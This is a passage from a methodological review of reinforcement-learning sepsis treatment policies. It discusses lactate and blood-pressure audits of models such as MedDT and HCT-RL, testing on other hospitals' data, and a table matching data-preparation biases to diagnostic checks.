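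Ren and Liao attribute MedDT's behaviour to comfort care, where doctors reduce treatment while lactate is high. This is plausible, but they did not identify those patients or retrain the policy without them. Their pipeline also follows the AI Clinician's, which tries to exclude such stays. Alternatively, the audit may have created impossible patients, because it changed the lactate but left the earlier doses as they were. MedDT might therefore be given the record of a patient who had extreme lactate for 24 hours and whose doctors had done nothing. To help separate these explanations, one could exclude patients whose notes record a decision to limit treatment, retrain MedDT and repeat the audit.

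A policy can also pass an audit and still recommend the wrong dose. The treatment HCT-RL recommended had a rank correlation of 1.00 with lactate, which shows only that treatment increased with each higher lactate level, even if only slightly. A policy that gives every patient far too much could get the same result. Overtreatment is a concern for HCT-RL because it leaves out past treatment, and that omission led to severe overtreatment in Lu and colleagues' study. Ren and Liao present the audits as a minimum safety screen and say that policies that pass still need prospective testing.

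Lowering the blood pressure given to the policy and checking how its recommended dose changes is probably the most useful audit for bias from data preparation. In the earlier example of same-window pairing, doctors appeared to give a vasopressor far more often at a pressure of 65 than at 50. A policy that learned this pattern would reduce the dose as the pressure fell, and the audit would show this immediately.

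### Data from other hospitals and departments

Ren and Liao repeated the creatinine and blood pressure audits on MIMIC-IV without retraining, but reported no lactate result for that dataset. MIMIC-IV is also a limited test of whether a policy works elsewhere, because it comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III and covers some of the same years.

Moving a policy to another department is a harder test. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) examines this. Ren and Liao cite it as independent evidence that policies trained in intensive care have problems in new settings. Data preparation gives some reasons to expect such problems. A patient who has just reached the emergency department has few earlier measurements and perhaps no laboratory results, so the pipeline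 must fill in much of the state, whereas an intensive-care trajectory can begin a day before the onset of sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, also warns that sepsis tools are sensitive to how researchers label the data and may not work as well in other settings.

Testing a policy on another hospital's records is most useful for finding out whether it depends on local habits, such as which patients get a lactate test or how promptly nurses record a dose. A poor result is hard to interpret, though, because the patients and treatments also differ. A good result can mislead if the same code prepared both hospitals' records. For example, if the code pairs each treatment with the patient's state from the same time window, it would hide a drug's effect in both sets of records, and the agreement between them would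 look like confirmation.

Since each check misses some errors, researchers need several of them. The table gives the most promising one for each bias:

| Bias | Check most likely to reveal it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| False endings at a cut-off | predicted and observed endings at each step | too many predicted endings before the cut-off |
| State without elapsed time | simulated lengths under the clinicians' policy | too many very short and very long stays |
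| Comfort-care exclusion that depends on death | rebuilding without the rule | different vasopressor recommendations |
| Copied withdrawal of treatment | lactate audit | less treatment as lactate rises |
| Filled-in measurements | rebuilding with another filling method | different doses for rarely tested patients |
| Unrecorded doses | trajectory inspection | treatment in the notes but not in the data |
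| Averages that hide brief changes | imaginary drug with no effect | an apparent benefit or harm |
| Same-window pairing | timestamps in each row | measurements taken after treatment began |
| Reversed order under shifted pairing | count of readings and responses | many pairs in the same window |
| State that omits recorded details | predicting doctors' doses with and without the original measurements | better predictions with them |
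| Diagnosis missing from the data | trajectory inspection | predicted recovery that the notes make implausible |
| Brief high doses coded as long ones | rebuilding with average doses | different recommendations for high doses |
| Rare treatments with lucky results | list of recommendations that doctors rarely chose | high doses based on a few patients |
| Dependence on local recording habits | data from another hospital | different recommendations for similar patients |
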